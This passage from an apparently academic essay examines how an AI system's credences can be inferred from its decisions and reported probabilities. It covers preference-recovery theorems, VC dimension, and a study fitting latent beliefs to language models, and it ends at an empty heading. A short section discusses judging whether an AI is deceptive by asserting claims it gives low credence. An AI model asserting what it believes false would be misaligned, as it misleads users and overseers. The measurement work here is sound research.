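The set of candidate preferences must also be closed, which means that a sequence of candidates cannot converge on a preference outside the set. Suppose the options are the numbers from 0 to 1, the subject prefers larger numbers, and the experimenter never offers 0. Consider a utility function that equals 1 at the option 0, falls linearly to 0 at the option 1/k, and climbs back to 1 at the option 1. If 1/k is smaller than every option offered so far, this function fits all the choices. Without the requirement that the set be closed, the experimenter could keep fitting such functions with ever larger k, always ranking the worst option,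 0, as joint best.

In the *Supplement to “Recovering Preferences from Finite Data”* (2021), Chambers, Echenique and Lambert construct a more extreme case. Their fitted utility rises to 1 and falls to −1 between every two neighbouring options in the data, while the utilities of those options stay between −1/2 and 1/2. As the options fill the scale, the fitted utility places much better and much worse options right beside each one, so the fitted preferences approach total indifference, whatever the subject's true preference is.

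Finally, the experimenter must use a set of options that comes arbitrarily close to every possible option, and must eventually offer every pair from that set.

Under these assumptions, and a technical condition on the set of options, every sequence of fitting preferences converges on the subject's true preference if that preference is among the candidates. In the proof, each choice either rules out candidates or leaves the set unchanged. Any two different candidates strictly disagree about some pair that the experimenter will eventually offer, so only one can fit every choice. After any finite number of choices, several candidates may still fit, in which case the preference is only partially identified.

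### From unknown utilities to unknown credences

One of the main applications in the paper is to lotteries with known probabilities, where the unknown is how much the subject values each prize. The value of a lottery is

Σ (known probability × unknown utility).

If the payoffs of a bet are already in utility units, its value is

Σ (unknown credence × known payoff).

This is the same kind of sum with the roles exchanged, and the assumptions hold here too. Adding a small amount ε to every payoff of a bet raises its expected utility by ε whatever the credences are. This breaks any tie, so the preferences are locally strict. Credences are non-negative numbers that add up to 1, and any limit of such numbers has the same properties. Together with local strictness, this makes the set of candidate preferences closed. If the bets are varied enough, credences that fit the growing record of choices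 therefore converge to the true ones.

The supplement extends the analysis to cases where both credences and utilities are unknown. Each option in these cases assigns a lottery over prizes to each state of the world. Once the experimenter fixes a scale for the utilities, every preference in the class corresponds to exactly one pair of credences and utilities. This requires each prize to have the same utility in every state. Otherwise the method can converge on the wrong credence, as it would for the ticket buyer that valued money twice as much if E occurred.

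Even when only one pair of beliefs and utilities fits the preferences, estimates of that pair may not converge to it. In *Recovering Utility* (2023), the same three economists point out that an experimenter could represent the correct preference at every step with ever flatter utilities that approach a constant. They show that for options that pay money, fixing the utilities of the lowest and highest amounts at 0 and 1 prevents this. Beliefs and utilities then converge whenever the preferences do.

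### Fitting choices that contain errors

If the subject makes mistakes, there may be no candidate that fits every choice. Chambers and colleagues then select the candidate that contradicts the smallest share of the choices. They call this the Kemeny-minimizing estimator, after a measure of distance between two rankings that counts the pairs they order differently. For threshold decisions, this amounts to dropping as few decisions as possible.

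The estimate provably converges on the true preference if the experimenter draws the options independently at random, exact ties almost never occur, and the subject is always more likely to choose the better option than the worse one. The experimenter does not need to know the error rates, which can differ from pair to pair. Because the options are drawn at random, the same pair almost never comes up twice, so it does not matter whether the subject would answer a repeated question independently or in the same way. If ties were common, the preference would be only partially identified, even with unlimited data.

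The theorem does not solve the problem of biased weights. The AI that has a credence of 0.5 but counts false positives double chooses exactly as an unbiased AI with a credence of 1/3 would. The estimator would recover its choices correctly, but the experimenter would still infer the wrong credence.

Threshold decisions show why the method works. Suppose the thresholds are uniformly random, the AI has a credence of 0.34 and its accuracy is 0.8. On average, the true credence contradicts 20% of the choices. A candidate of 0.50 gives different answers at the 16% of thresholds between 0.34 and 0.50, where it contradicts 80% of the choices. In total it contradicts

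0.84 × 0.2 + 0.16 × 0.8 = 29.6%.

More generally, a candidate at distance η from the true credence contradicts an extra share 0.6η of the choices, so with enough data the best-fitting candidate must be close to the true credence.

This gap also determines how much data is enough. Let r(η) be the smallest gap for any candidate at least η away from the truth. Let N(η, δ) be the number of choices needed for the estimate to be within η of the truth with probability at least 1 − δ. As long as the class of preferences is not too flexible, Chambers and colleagues show that

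N(η, δ) = O((1/r(η)²) ln(1/δ)),

where O means that N grows no faster than this expression, up to a constant factor. With r(η) = 0.6η, halving the permitted error multiplies the bound by 4. If accuracy instead falls to 50% as the threshold approaches the credence, so that it equals 0.5 plus the distance between them, then r(η) = η² and halving the error multiplies the bound by 16.

For lotteries over d prizes, the stated rate is

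N(η, δ) = O((1/η^(8(d−1)+4k)) ln(1/δ)).

Here k describes how quickly accuracy falls towards 50% as two options become equally good, and k = 0 means accuracy always stays at least a fixed amount above 50%. With three prizes and k = 0, the exponent is 16, so halving the error multiplies the bound by 65,536. If the credences over s states are also unknown, the exponent rises to 8s(d − 1) + 4k. These are upper bounds, so a well-designed experiment may need far fewer choices.

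### How flexible a theory is

These results measure a theory's flexibility by its Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension. This is the largest n such that, for some list of n questions, the theory can explain every possible pattern of answers.

For threshold decisions about one event, the dimension is 1. At a single threshold of 0.3, some credences would lead the AI to act and others to hold back. With two thresholds, at least one pattern of choices is impossible. For example, no credence would lead the AI to hold back at 0.3 and act at 0.6. With a dimension of 1 and an accuracy of 0.8, the version of the bound with explicit constants requires about 20 million choices to get within 0.1 of the true credence with 95% confidence. The nine repeated thresholds needed only 261 choices, so the general bound doesn't help an experimenter decide how many choices to plan for.

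Basu and Echenique (2020), in *On the falsifiability and learnability of decision theories*, use the VC dimension to ask when evidence for a theory should convince a sceptic. They imagine a theorist who designs an experiment to support her theory and a journal editor who suspects that no result could have contradicted it. If the experiment has more questions than the theory's VC dimension, some pattern of answers must contradict the theory, whichever questions she chose.

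Basu and Echenique consider choices between pairs of options with payoffs in utility units. Under expected utility, the VC dimension grows in proportion to the number of states of the world. They say it equals that number, but it should be one lower. Their argument for n states requires a subject who gives every state a credence below 1/n, which is impossible if the credences add up to 1. More generally, only n − 1 of the credences can vary freely, and n questions cannot divide a space of n − 1 dimensions into all 2ⁿ patterns of answers. Expected utility is easy to test under either figure. With the corrected one, if there are ten states, any ten questions have at least one pattern of answers that would contradict expected utility.

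More permissive theories are harder to test. Choquet expected utility, in which the weights on events need not add up as probabilities do, has a VC dimension of at least 252 with ten states and at least 184,756 with twenty.

Basu and Echenique also study the max–min model, in which the agent has a set of probability functions, or priors. The agent scores each option by its lowest expected utility under any of these priors and chooses the option with the highest score. E-admissibility and maximality, by contrast, can permit several options without ranking them.

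With only two states, the max–min model has a VC dimension of 2. Consider a bet that wins 2 if E occurs and loses 1 otherwise, and a second bet with the payoffs reversed. For an agent with a single credence c in E, the bets have expected values 3c − 1 and 2 − 3c. The agent strictly prefers to decline the first only if c < 1/3 and the second only if c > 2/3, so it can't strictly prefer to decline both. A max–min agent whose priors for E run from 0.2 to 0.8 values each bet at its worst-case expectation, −0.4, and declines both.

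With three or more states, the VC dimension is infinite. Basu and Echenique prove this with bets whose payoffs lie along a curve, and a simple version shows how it works. For any r between 0 and 1, let bet r pay r in the first state and 1 − r² in the second, and lose r(1 − r) in the third. Now take a prior that gives the three states probabilities in the proportions

(1 − s)² : s² : 1 + s².

Multiplying the payoffs by these weights and adding them up gives (r − s)², so under this prior bet s breaks even and every other bet has a positive expected payoff. Moving a tiny amount of probability to the third state makes the expected payoff of bet s negative, while the other bets on the list stay profitable.

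For example, with s = 0.5 the proportions give probabilities of 1/7, 1/7 and 5/7. If we change these to 0.14, 0.14 and 0.72, the expected payoff is −0.005 for bet 0.5 and about 0.047 for bets 0.2 and 0.8. An agent with one such prior for each bet it declined would decline exactly those bets and accept the rest. If it accepted every bet, a single prior that gives the first state probability 1 would fit its choices. The max–min model would fit any set of answers, even with a thousand such bets on the list.

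A subject could still refute the model by declining a bet that pays in every state. But the number of choices a set of priors explains is not by itself evidence for the model, because the model might have fit any answers to those questions.

The infinite VC dimension also limits prediction. Basu and Echenique call a theory learnable if some finite number of error-free choices is enough to predict further choices accurately, with high probability, for any preference the subject may have and any distribution of questions. Predicting all but a share ε of choices with probability at least 1 − δ takes on the order of (V + ln(1/δ))/ε observed choices, where V is the VC dimension. If V is infinite, no finite number is enough for every preference and distribution, so a fitted set of priors can match every recorded choice and still predict new ones badly.

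The VC result is compatible with the convergence results. In *Recovering Utility*, Chambers and colleagues include max–min preferences and show that as the preferences converge, so do the sets of priors. An experimenter who asks suitable questions can therefore approach the true set, but by the VC result, no fixed number of choices is enough for every set of priors and every source of questions. Basu and Echenique note that the VC dimension becomes finite if the analyst limits how many extreme points the set of priors can have.

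The same difficulty arises with a single event under E-admissibility and maximality. If an AI's credal set includes every probability from 0 to 1 for the event, both rules permit the AI to act or hold back at any threshold, so that set is compatible with any record of threshold decisions.

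## Sixteen prompts and a noisy model: what a fitted belief owes to its assumptions

An observer with a statistical model of an AI's mistakes can turn a few noisy answers into a single estimate of the AI's credence. Smolin and Wilder built one for language models, and it predicts the language models' answers well. But its credence estimates depend heavily on assumptions that checking those predictions does not test.

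### Cases and prompts

Smolin and Wilder gave nine language models 500 cases in each of three domains. In the first, each case was a patient from a US national health survey, and the unknown was whether the patient had chronic kidney disease. In the second, each case was a partial transcript of Werewolf, a game in which players try to work out which of them is secretly a werewolf, and the unknown was whether a particular player was one. In the third, each case described two conditions in a social-science survey experiment, and the unknown was whether the average outcome was higher under Condition A than Condition B.

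Sixteen prompts accompanied each case. Three asked how likely the event was, and the language model had to answer with a number, with one of five phrases from "very unlikely" to "very likely", or with one of five probability ranges. The other thirteen asked for a decision. One of these stated no stakes and simply asked, for example, whether to screen the patient. The remaining twelve stated the stakes in three ways, each with r set to 2, 4, 9 and 19:

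- act if the probability is at least 1/(r + 1);
- accept or decline a bet that gains r points if the event occurs and loses 1 point otherwise;
- decide, given that a false negative costs r times as much as a false positive.

Under the expected utility rule, the bet and the costs also have a threshold of 1/(r + 1), so all three framings have the same thresholds of 33.3%, 20%, 10% and 5%.

### From answers to a number

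The statistical model gives each case one hidden number z between 0 and 1, which Smolin and Wilder interpret as the language model's degree of belief. It works with log odds, logit(z) = ln(z/(1 − z)). For decision j, the probability of acting is given by

logit Pr(a_j = 1 | z) = α_j + β_j logit(z), with β_j > 0.

Acting and holding back are equally likely when logit(z) = −α_j/β_j. If we call the value of z at that point t_j, the equation becomes

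odds of acting = [(z/(1 − z)) / (t_j/(1 − t_j))]^β_j.

Suppose t_j is 0.2 and β_j is 2. At z = 0.3, the odds of acting are (0.429/0.25)² ≈ 2.94, so the probability of acting is about 75%. A larger β_j makes the switch sharper, and an error-free AI corresponds to an infinite β_j.

The numerical report gets a different equation:

report | z ~ Beta(zφ, (1 − z)φ).

This distribution has mean z and variance z(1 − z)/(φ + 1). With φ = 24 and z = 0.2, reports have mean 0.2 and standard deviation 0.08. The phrases and probability ranges follow a logit equation with several cut-offs.

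The sixteen answers are independent given z, so z has to account for everything they have in common. Smolin and Wilder also estimated the distribution of z across cases. They fitted the coefficients on about 64% of the cases, used 16% to decide when to stop fitting, and tested predictions on the remaining 20%.

The restriction to rising curves matters because, as they note, a single real number can encode any behaviour if the curves are flexible enough. They drew on two conditions from *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, 2026), both of which can be tested without assuming a utility function. The first is that a belief should contain all the information about the outcome that the agent uses in its decisions, and the second is that choices should shift in a consistent direction as the belief rises.

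### How well one number predicts

In the main test, Smolin and Wilder estimated z from the three likelihood answers and predicted the thirteen decisions, then did the reverse. They measured success partly by the concordance index, the share of pairs of cases that the predictions ranked correctly (guessing scores 0.5). The most capable language models scored between 0.8 and 0.95, and the predictions explained 60% to 90% of the variance in their answers. Less capable models scored lower. Weak models were more likely to act when z was higher, but the relationship was loose. Strong models came close to switching at a threshold.

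A harder test used coefficients fitted on two framings or two domains to predict decisions in the third. For the most capable language models, concordance stayed close to 1 and the explained variance was roughly 60% to 80%. Weaker models lost more accuracy when the framing or domain was new.

The framing changed the decisions of weaker language models, which often needed a higher z to accept a bet than to act on an equivalent stated threshold. Smolin and Wilder point out that risk aversion could explain this. GPT-5.6 Terra, the strongest of the three language models whose thresholds they plotted, was largely free of framing effects, and its fitted thresholds were closest to the stated ones.

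They also estimated z from the numerical report alone. For the best language models, this recovered over 90% of the predictive performance of all the other answers combined. This percentage measures concordance above chance, so if the full set of answers scores 0.90, a single report that recovers 90% scores 0.86. Reports from weak language models recovered less.

### Five cells

If we replace the error equation with the assumptions that the AI makes no errors and accepts the stated stakes, the twelve decisions can place its credence in one of only five cells.

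| Thresholds at which the AI acts | Identified set |
|---|---|
| None | [0, 0.05] |
| 5% | [0.05, 0.10] |
| 5% and 10% | [0.10, 0.20] |
| 5%, 10% and 20% | [0.20, 1/3] |
| All four | [1/3, 1] |

The second and third framings only repeat the thresholds of the first, so they test the assumptions without narrowing the set. The decision with no stated stakes gives no bound unless we assume something about what the AI wants. In the forecasting domain, this decision may not depend on the credence alone. The AI is asked which condition to test further to find large effects, so the likely size of the difference matters too.

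The last cell covers two-thirds of the scale. The event was true in about 48% of the Werewolf test cases and 40% of the forecasting ones, so a well-calibrated AI's average credence would fall in this cell in both domains. An AI would make the same twelve decisions whether it was 40% or 95% sure.

The fitted statistical model can still give a single number inside this cell, because it treats the rate of mistakes as evidence of how far the credence is from the threshold. Suppose we know that an AI is indifferent at 1/3 and acts 80% of the time at that threshold. The odds of acting are then 4, and the implied credence depends on the slope:

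- with β = 1, z/(1 − z) = 0.5 × 4 = 2, so z is about 0.67;
- with β = 2, z/(1 − z) = 0.5 × √4 = 1, so z is 0.50;
- with β = 4, z/(1 − z) = 0.5 × 4^(1/4) ≈ 0.71, so z is about 0.41.

If the AI makes mistakes 20% of the time whatever its credence, acting 80% of the time is compatible with any credence from 1/3 to 1. These four answers use the same data and differ only in the assumption about errors.

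Smolin and Wilder asked each question once per case, so they could not observe such a rate for any single case. Given the curve, one answer is still evidence for some credences over others. With β = 2, an AI with z = 0.8 acts at this threshold with probability 0.985, and an AI with z = 0.5 does so with probability 0.8. One decision to act therefore favours 0.8 over 0.5 by a factor of 1.23. Acting in all three framings raises the factor to 1.23³, or about 1.86, but only if the mistakes are independent.

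Smolin and Wilder checked for some of these problems. They replaced the straight lines in the logit equations with flexible rising curves, and in a separate test gave each case two hidden numbers instead of one. Neither change noticeably improved the predictions. The simpler model is therefore a reasonable choice for prediction, but models with similar accuracy can still give different values of z for the same case.

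### Without the reported probability

Now suppose we keep the logit curves but leave out the numerical report. Choose any number a and any positive b, and replace every z with a new value z′ such that

logit(z′) = a + b logit(z).

The free coefficients can absorb this change. If we set β_j′ = β_j/b and α_j′ = α_j − aβ_j/b, then

α_j′ + β_j′ logit(z′) = α_j − aβ_j/b + (β_j/b)(a + b logit(z)) = α_j + β_j logit(z).

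Every decision is exactly as probable as before. An example is a decision with t_j = 0.25 and β_j = 2, compared under two rescalings.

| Original z | With a = ln 3, b = 1 | With a = 0, b = 2 | Probability of acting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.012 | 10% |
| 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 50% |
| 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 90% |
| 0.75 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 98.8% |

The first rescaling moves the fitted threshold to 0.50 and leaves the slope at 2. The second moves the threshold to 0.10 and cuts the slope to 1. We could not work out which column holds the AI's credences from any number of further decisions. All three columns rank the cases in the same order of likelihood, so the decisions determine that order but not the credences themselves.

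The phrases and probability ranges don't help fix the scale, because their cut-offs are also free coefficients and adjust in the same way, even though the ranges have stated edges. Only the numerical report fixes the scale, through the assumption that reports average z.

Educational testing has the same problem when it estimates students' ability from right and wrong answers. Choi (2026), in *An Anchored Logistic Family for Bounded Trait Measurement and Growth*, explains that any increasing transformation of ability leaves the likelihood unchanged if the description of the test questions changes to match. The zero point and the unit have to come from outside the data. According to *Accounting for Measurement Bias* (2025), only linear transformations are still allowed once we assume a logistic curve. In each of the table's three columns, neighbouring cases are equally far apart in log odds.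 If the curves could take any rising shape, the data would determine only the order of the cases and not this relative spacing.

The distribution of z across cases has to change along with the curves, as *Extended Asymptotic Identifiability of Nonparametric Item Response Models* (2023) shows for tests. Smolin and Wilder estimate this distribution from seven fixed control points, which cannot reproduce every rescaling exactly. Without the report, their program might fit one scale slightly better than others, but only because of where the control points are.

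### The stated thresholds as an alternative anchor

The main equation ignores the numbers in the decision prompts. In their tests across framings and domains, Smolin and Wilder used an equation that includes the stated threshold τ_j:

logit Pr(a_j = 1 | z) = α + β[logit(z) − logit(τ_j)].

Here α and β are the same for every threshold. If we replace logit(z) with a + b logit(z), the coefficient on logit(τ_j) must stay β while the coefficient on the original logit(z) becomes bβ, so the probabilities stay the same only if b = 1. The shift a is still free, because α can change to α − aβ. Stated thresholds therefore fix the unit of the scale but not its zero point.

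The remaining freedom is the same as not knowing K, the ratio of the weight the AI gives to false positives to the stated weight. Here, K = e^(−α/β). If we assume that the AI adopts the stakes exactly, then α = 0 and there is no shift. The decisions would then determine the numbers without any report.

An observer can therefore assume that reports are on the right scale and test the thresholds, or assume that the AI follows the thresholds and test the reports. Smolin and Wilder took the first approach, and strong language models came close to passing. This is better evidence for the models' reported credences than a high concordance score, because distorted reports would normally have moved the fitted thresholds away from the stated ones.

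Suppose an AI follows the stated thresholds but shrinks its log odds by a factor of √3 when it reports a probability. It then reports a credence of 0.20 as about 0.31 and a credence of 0.05 as about 0.15. An observer who uses these reports to measure credence will fit thresholds of 0.31 and 0.15, where the prompts stated 0.20 and 0.05.

The two anchors are not fully independent. The prompts included an instruction to reason before answering, so a language model could write down a probability while reasoning about a decision and compare it with the threshold. Any distortion in how it produces numbers would then affect both the report and the decision. An interpretationist might reply that a number that guides the decision in this way simply is the credence.

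### Can the report bear the weight?

Language models' forecasts tend to lean towards 0.5. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) gives the example of a forecast of 0.6 for an event with a true probability of 0.85, and *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) also describes forecasts that are mostly more cautious than market prices. The usual correction is Platt scaling, which replaces a forecast's log odds x with a + bx. The decisions identify log odds only up to a transformation of this form.

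The right correction is not settled. With a = 0, raising a forecast of 0.6 to 0.85 requires b to be about 4.3, while b = √3 raises it only to 0.67. In *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (2026), a correction with b = √3 made forecasts slightly worse, raising their mean squared error from 0.152 to 0.154.

These comparisons are with outcomes or market prices, and a poor forecast of 0.6 can still be an honest report of a credence of 0.6. Caution makes the report a bad anchor only if the AI's decisions reflect a more extreme credence than the one it reports.

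If we anchored z to the probability a language model gives its answer, instead of to its verbal report, the same decisions could yield different credences. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, measured both kinds of confidence in four language models answering multiple-choice questions. They used the probability of the chosen answer, corrected by dividing its log odds by a constant, and a verbal rating that the language model gave separately. When they later allowed the language models to abstain, each measure predicted abstention even after they accounted for the other, although the verbal rating was worse at separating right answers from wrong ones. They concluded that both measures lose information from a richer internal state.

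Researchers also treat reported beliefs as fixed when they estimate a language model's preferences. In their study of medical decisions, Yamin and colleagues took the reported probabilities as given and solved for the loss function. Any distortion in the reports would then distort the estimated loss function.

### The credence of a model or of a run

So far we have assumed that all sixteen answers reflect the same credences. But each prompt started a new run, and the model reasoned before each answer, so it could have reached different credences about the same case in different runs.

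Smolin and Wilder tested this with Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2 on 30 cases per domain. They had each language model reason about a case five times without telling it to commit to a number. They then started five new runs from each piece of reasoning and asked for a probability in each run. This gave 750 reports per language model and domain.

The intraclass correlation, the share of the variation in reports about one case that comes from differences between the branches, was typically about 0.5. Suppose the 25 reports on a case have a standard deviation of 0.10, and so a variance of 0.01. Half of that variance, 0.005, lies between branches, so the difference between the average reports of two branches has a variance of 0.01 and a standard deviation of 0.10. Two runs of the same language model on the same patient could easily fall in different cells. The other half of the variation arises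 after the shared reasoning, from further reasoning, noise in the report or perhaps a belief state that permits more than one answer.

In a second experiment, Smolin and Wilder used 20 pieces of reasoning per case and asked all sixteen questions after each one. Answers given after one piece of reasoning helped to predict answers given after another, but answers given after the same piece usually predicted better, sometimes by a wide margin. Runs with the same weights have similar beliefs, which then diverge as each run reasons.

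Combining decisions from separate runs can therefore produce bounds on a credence that no run had. Suppose one run reaches a credence of 0.24 and acts at the 20% threshold in the first framing, while another reaches 0.17 and does not act at the same threshold in the second framing. If we assume a single credence c, the two decisions imply c ≥ 0.20 and c ≤ 0.20, so pooling the runs shrinks the identified set to the single point 0.20, even though neither run had that credence.

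To bound the credence of one run, an observer should therefore ask every question from the same saved reasoning, in separate branches so that one answer cannot influence the next. If each branch reasons further before it answers, the bounds are only approximate. An observer who pools fresh runs, as in the main experiment, learns about something more like the centre around which a language model's runs vary. That may be better for predicting how the model will treat the next thousand patients, but it is the wrong quantity for judging whether the model misled somebody in a particular conversation.

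Philosophers disagree about which of these is the believer. Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, favours a virtual entity tied to a conversation over the abstract model or the hardware. According to Beckmann and Butlin (2026), in *Where is the Mind?*, two of his reasons are that the abstract model does not change during a conversation and that its behaviour varies too much between contexts to form one coherent character. Beckmann and Butlin themselves defend the view that the believer is the language model as it runs in a single conversation, because information from earlier text continues to shape later processing. They also take seriously two views that tie the believer to a persona, a stable character that the language model adopts. On one of these views, the believer could extend across many conversations.

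The branching results are compatible with several of these views, but they show that the choice measurably changes the bounds.

### Does good prediction settle the credence?

Smolin and Wilder defend predictive success as the test because evaluators and users want to know what an AI will do in new circumstances. A lie detector, for instance, is useful only if the beliefs it attributes also predict new behaviour. The paper's predictions held in new framings and domains, which fitting a separate curve to each prompt would not guarantee. Smolin and Wilder also required that a higher z never make an AI less likely to act, as should be true of a belief. For capable language models, the decisions contained little information about the true outcome beyond what z provided.

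This is a good case for attributing some ordered, belief-like quantity to capable language models, but many sets of credences may still fit the data. The economist Milton Friedman, who judged theories by their predictions, advised scientists to choose among equally successful hypotheses by simplicity and fruitfulness, though he admitted that the choice was partly arbitrary. In *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*, Dominitz and Manski (2025) ask why scientists should choose one at all, when they could report what follows under every plausible hypothesis that fits the data.

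The rescaled credences are hypotheses of this kind, and held-out data cannot separate them. They predict the same decisions with the same probabilities. They also predict the same reports if, instead of assuming that reports average z′, we assume that the average report is the number whose log odds are (logit(z′) − a)/b. That number is the original z, so every prediction in the study is unchanged. The equation that makes reports average z is therefore a choice of scale, and no concordance score or share of explained variance can confirm it.

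This uncertainty matters when judging whether an AI is being deceptive. If an AI asserts a claim to which the fitted model gives a z of 0.25, it seems to have said something it thought false. But if a = ln 3, its credence in the claim would be 0.50, and the evidence of deception would be much weaker.

An observer can follow Dominitz and Manski by stating which rescalings are plausible and reporting the full range of credences they allow. Suppose b lies between 1 and √3, because reports may be too cautious, and e^a lies between 1/2 and 2, because the zero point may also be misplaced. A fitted z of 0.25 has odds of 1/3. The lowest compatible odds are (1/3)^√3 × 1/2 ≈ 0.075 and the highest are 1/3 × 2 ≈ 0.67, so the credence lies between about 0.07 and 0.40.

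## Clinical decisions when the utilities are unknown

An AI that recommends a treatment or a diagnosis is often not told how bad each possible mistake would be. Its decision then depends on its credence that the patient is ill and on how bad it considers a missed illness relative to a false alarm, and an observer who sees only the decision knows neither of these.

### Bounding the cost ratio

Suppose that treating a healthy patient costs the AI 1 unit of utility, leaving an ill patient untreated costs r units, and the other two outcomes cost nothing. As in the earlier threshold decisions, an AI with credence c that the patient is ill then treats when

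c ≥ t, where t = 1/(r + 1).

Suppose the AI treats patient A but not patient B. If r could be any positive number, t could be anywhere between 0 and 1. An AI with r = 99 treats a patient it thinks is 1% likely to be ill, while an AI with r = 1/99 doesn't treat one it thinks is 98% likely to be ill. But if r is the same for both patients, then c_B ≤ t ≤ c_A, so the AI thinks A is at least as likely to be ill as B. From a longer record with the same r throughout, we could rank every treated patient at or above every untreated one, but we couldn't order the patients within either group.

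Assumptions about r turn this ranking into numbers.

| What the observer assumes about r | Threshold t | Treated patient | Untreated patient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | between 0 and 1 | (0, 1] | [0, 1) |
| At least 1 | above 0, up to 1/2 | (0, 1] | [0, 0.5] |
| Between 2 and 4 | 1/5 to 1/3 | [0.2, 1] | [0, 1/3] |
| Exactly 3 | 1/4 | [0.25, 1] | [0, 0.25] |

If we assume only that a missed case is at least as bad as a false alarm, the AI's credence that an untreated patient has the disease is at most 1/2, but we get no useful bound for treated patients. If a missed case is between 2 and 4 times as bad as a false alarm, the credence is at least 0.2 for each treated patient and at most 1/3 for each untreated patient. Ranking treated patients above untreated ones rules out some pairs of credences that these bounds allow. For example, credences of 0.25 for treated patient A and 0.30 for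 untreated patient B satisfy both bounds, but they would require a treatment threshold that is both at most 0.25 and at least 0.30, which is impossible.

If r can differ between patients, perhaps because the treatment is riskier for older people, we can no longer rank the AI's credences from its choices. With r = 3.5 for A and r = 2 for B, the thresholds are about 0.22 and 0.33, so an AI with credences of 0.25 for A and 0.30 for B treats only A, even though its credence for B is higher. The bounds of 0.2 and 1/3 still hold, because they depend only on the range of r.

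Clinical systems often have a third option, deferring to a human. Suppose deferring has a loss of 0.3 and r is between 2 and 4. Diagnosing illness then implies c ≥ 0.7, because its expected loss, 1 − c, can be at most 0.3. Diagnosing health implies rc ≤ 0.3, so c is at most 0.15. Deferring implies that c is between 0.075 and 0.7. If the loss from deferring might be zero, deferring could be a best choice at any credence, so it puts no bound on c.

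### Splitting credence from utility

An observer might try to learn r from other choices, for example by offering the AI bets for points on whether the patient is ill. If the AI values a point equally whether or not the patient is ill, the observer can infer its credence from the bets and then use the treatment decisions to put bounds on r.

State-dependent utility, which hid the ticket buyer's credence, defeats this plan too. If we multiply every utility in the ill state by k and divide the odds c/(1 − c) by k, the expected utility of every option changes by the same positive factor, so the AI's choices stay the same from every possible menu. Three AIs illustrate this:

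| Credence in illness | Value of a point if ill, relative to healthy | r |
|---|---|---|
| 1/9 | 2 | 12 |
| 1/5 | 1 | 6 |
| 1/3 | 1/2 | 3 |

All three accept a bet on illness when it wins at least 4 points for each point risked. All three also treat the patient, because the odds of illness times r equals 1.5 in each case. The choices determine only such products of probability and utility, no matter how many bets the observer adds.

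The observer can separate the AI's credences from its utilities only by assuming limits on k, the weight the AI gives the ill state relative to the healthy one. Suppose k is between 1/2 and 2, and r, the ratio of the benefit of treating an ill patient to the harm of treating a healthy one, would be between 2 and 4 if the AI weighted both states equally. The effective ratio kr is then between 1 and 8, so the credence threshold for treatment, 1/(1 + kr), is between 1/9 and 1/2. The AI's credence that a patient is ill is therefore at least 0.11 if it treats the patient and at most 0.5 if it doesn't.

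Economists have the same problem with human decision-makers. In *Identifying Prediction Mistakes in Observational Data*, Rambachan (2022) works out which assumptions let researchers detect systematic mistakes by doctors, judges and managers without knowing their preferences or information.

### Two conditions that need no utility function

Researchers can also ask an AI for its probabilities and test whether any utility function would make those probabilities fit its decisions. Yamin, Tang and colleagues did this in *Do LLMs Act Like Rational Agents?* (February 2026), which they later revised and retitled *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*. The two conditions that Smolin and Wilder later built into their statistical model come from this paper.

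The utility of an action is allowed to depend only on the action and whether the patient is ill. If it could also depend on the patient's other details, any decision could be explained, because the AI might like treating this particular patient. Wilder makes the general point in *Do LLMs have beliefs?* that sufficiently bizarre beliefs and preferences can explain any behaviour, so an observer needs some standard of rationality to attribute beliefs at all.

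The AI may also make mistakes. With credence b, it chooses each action a with probability λ_a, and it picks these probabilities to maximise

Σ λ_a v_a(b) − C(λ),

where v_a(b) is the expected utility of action a and C is a convex penalty. Without the penalty, the AI would always take the best action. The penalty spreads its choices out, and the usual logit model of choice is a special case.

The first condition is sufficiency, which means that once we know the AI's credence, we should learn nothing more about the outcome from its action. Suppose an AI reports a probability of 0.30 for each of 100 patients, of whom 30 are ill, and diagnoses 40 of them as ill. If 0.30 is all it knows, it should diagnose about 40% of each group, or 12 of the 30 ill patients and 28 of the 70 healthy ones. But if it diagnoses 24 ill patients and 16 healthy ones, then 60% of those it diagnosed are ill, compared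 with 10% of the rest. Its decisions must use information that the reported 0.30 leaves out. No utility function or aversion to risk can explain this, because either would apply equally to all 100 patients.

The second condition is cyclic monotonicity. Write q(b) for the shares in which the AI chooses its actions at credence b, and q(b)·v(b′) for the average expected utility of those shares at credence b′. For any list of credences b₁, …, b_M, with b₁ following b_M,

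Σ q(b_m)·v(b_m) ≥ Σ q(b_m)·v(b_(m+1)).

In words, the AI could not gain overall by swapping its chosen shares among the credences on the list. The penalty cancels because the same shares appear on both sides.

With only two states, the condition becomes much simpler. Let d_a be the utility of action a if the patient is ill minus its utility if the patient is healthy. The index Σ q_a(p)d_a must never fall as the probability p of illness rises. Since the utilities are unknown, the test looks for any values of d_a, not all equal, that achieve this. An example with three groups of patients shows how:

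| Reported probability | Diagnoses health | Defers | Diagnoses illness | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 70% | 30% | 0% | 0.1 |
| Middle | 20% | 60% | 20% | 0.4 |
| High | 10% | 30% | 60% | 0.7 |

The index assigns 0 to diagnosing health, 1/3 to deferring and 1 to diagnosing illness. It rises by 0.3 at each step, and no other values between 0 and 1 would make the smaller step larger. Yamin and colleagues report the smallest step under the best choice of values as a margin. Choices are strictly monotone if the margin is positive, only weakly monotone if it is zero, and violate monotonicity if it is negative. If an AI had only two actions and diagnosed illness in 20%, 60% and 40% of cases as its reports rose, its margin would be −0.2.

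The February version compared actions two at a time, which required the additional assumption that removing a third option would not change the odds between the other two. The revision does not need this assumption.

Yamin and colleagues prove that these two conditions are all that data on reports, outcomes and actions can test when the utility function is unknown. They do so by constructing an agent whose credences are the reported probabilities. If the choice shares are cyclically monotone, a theorem by R. Tyrrell Rockafellar guarantees that they are optimal under some convex penalty. An agent with this penalty chooses in exactly the observed shares. Sufficiency ensures that its choices also have the same relationship to the true outcomes as the AI's. Any further test on the same data would have to pass this agent, and therefore also the AI, because their data match.

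### Four diagnostic settings

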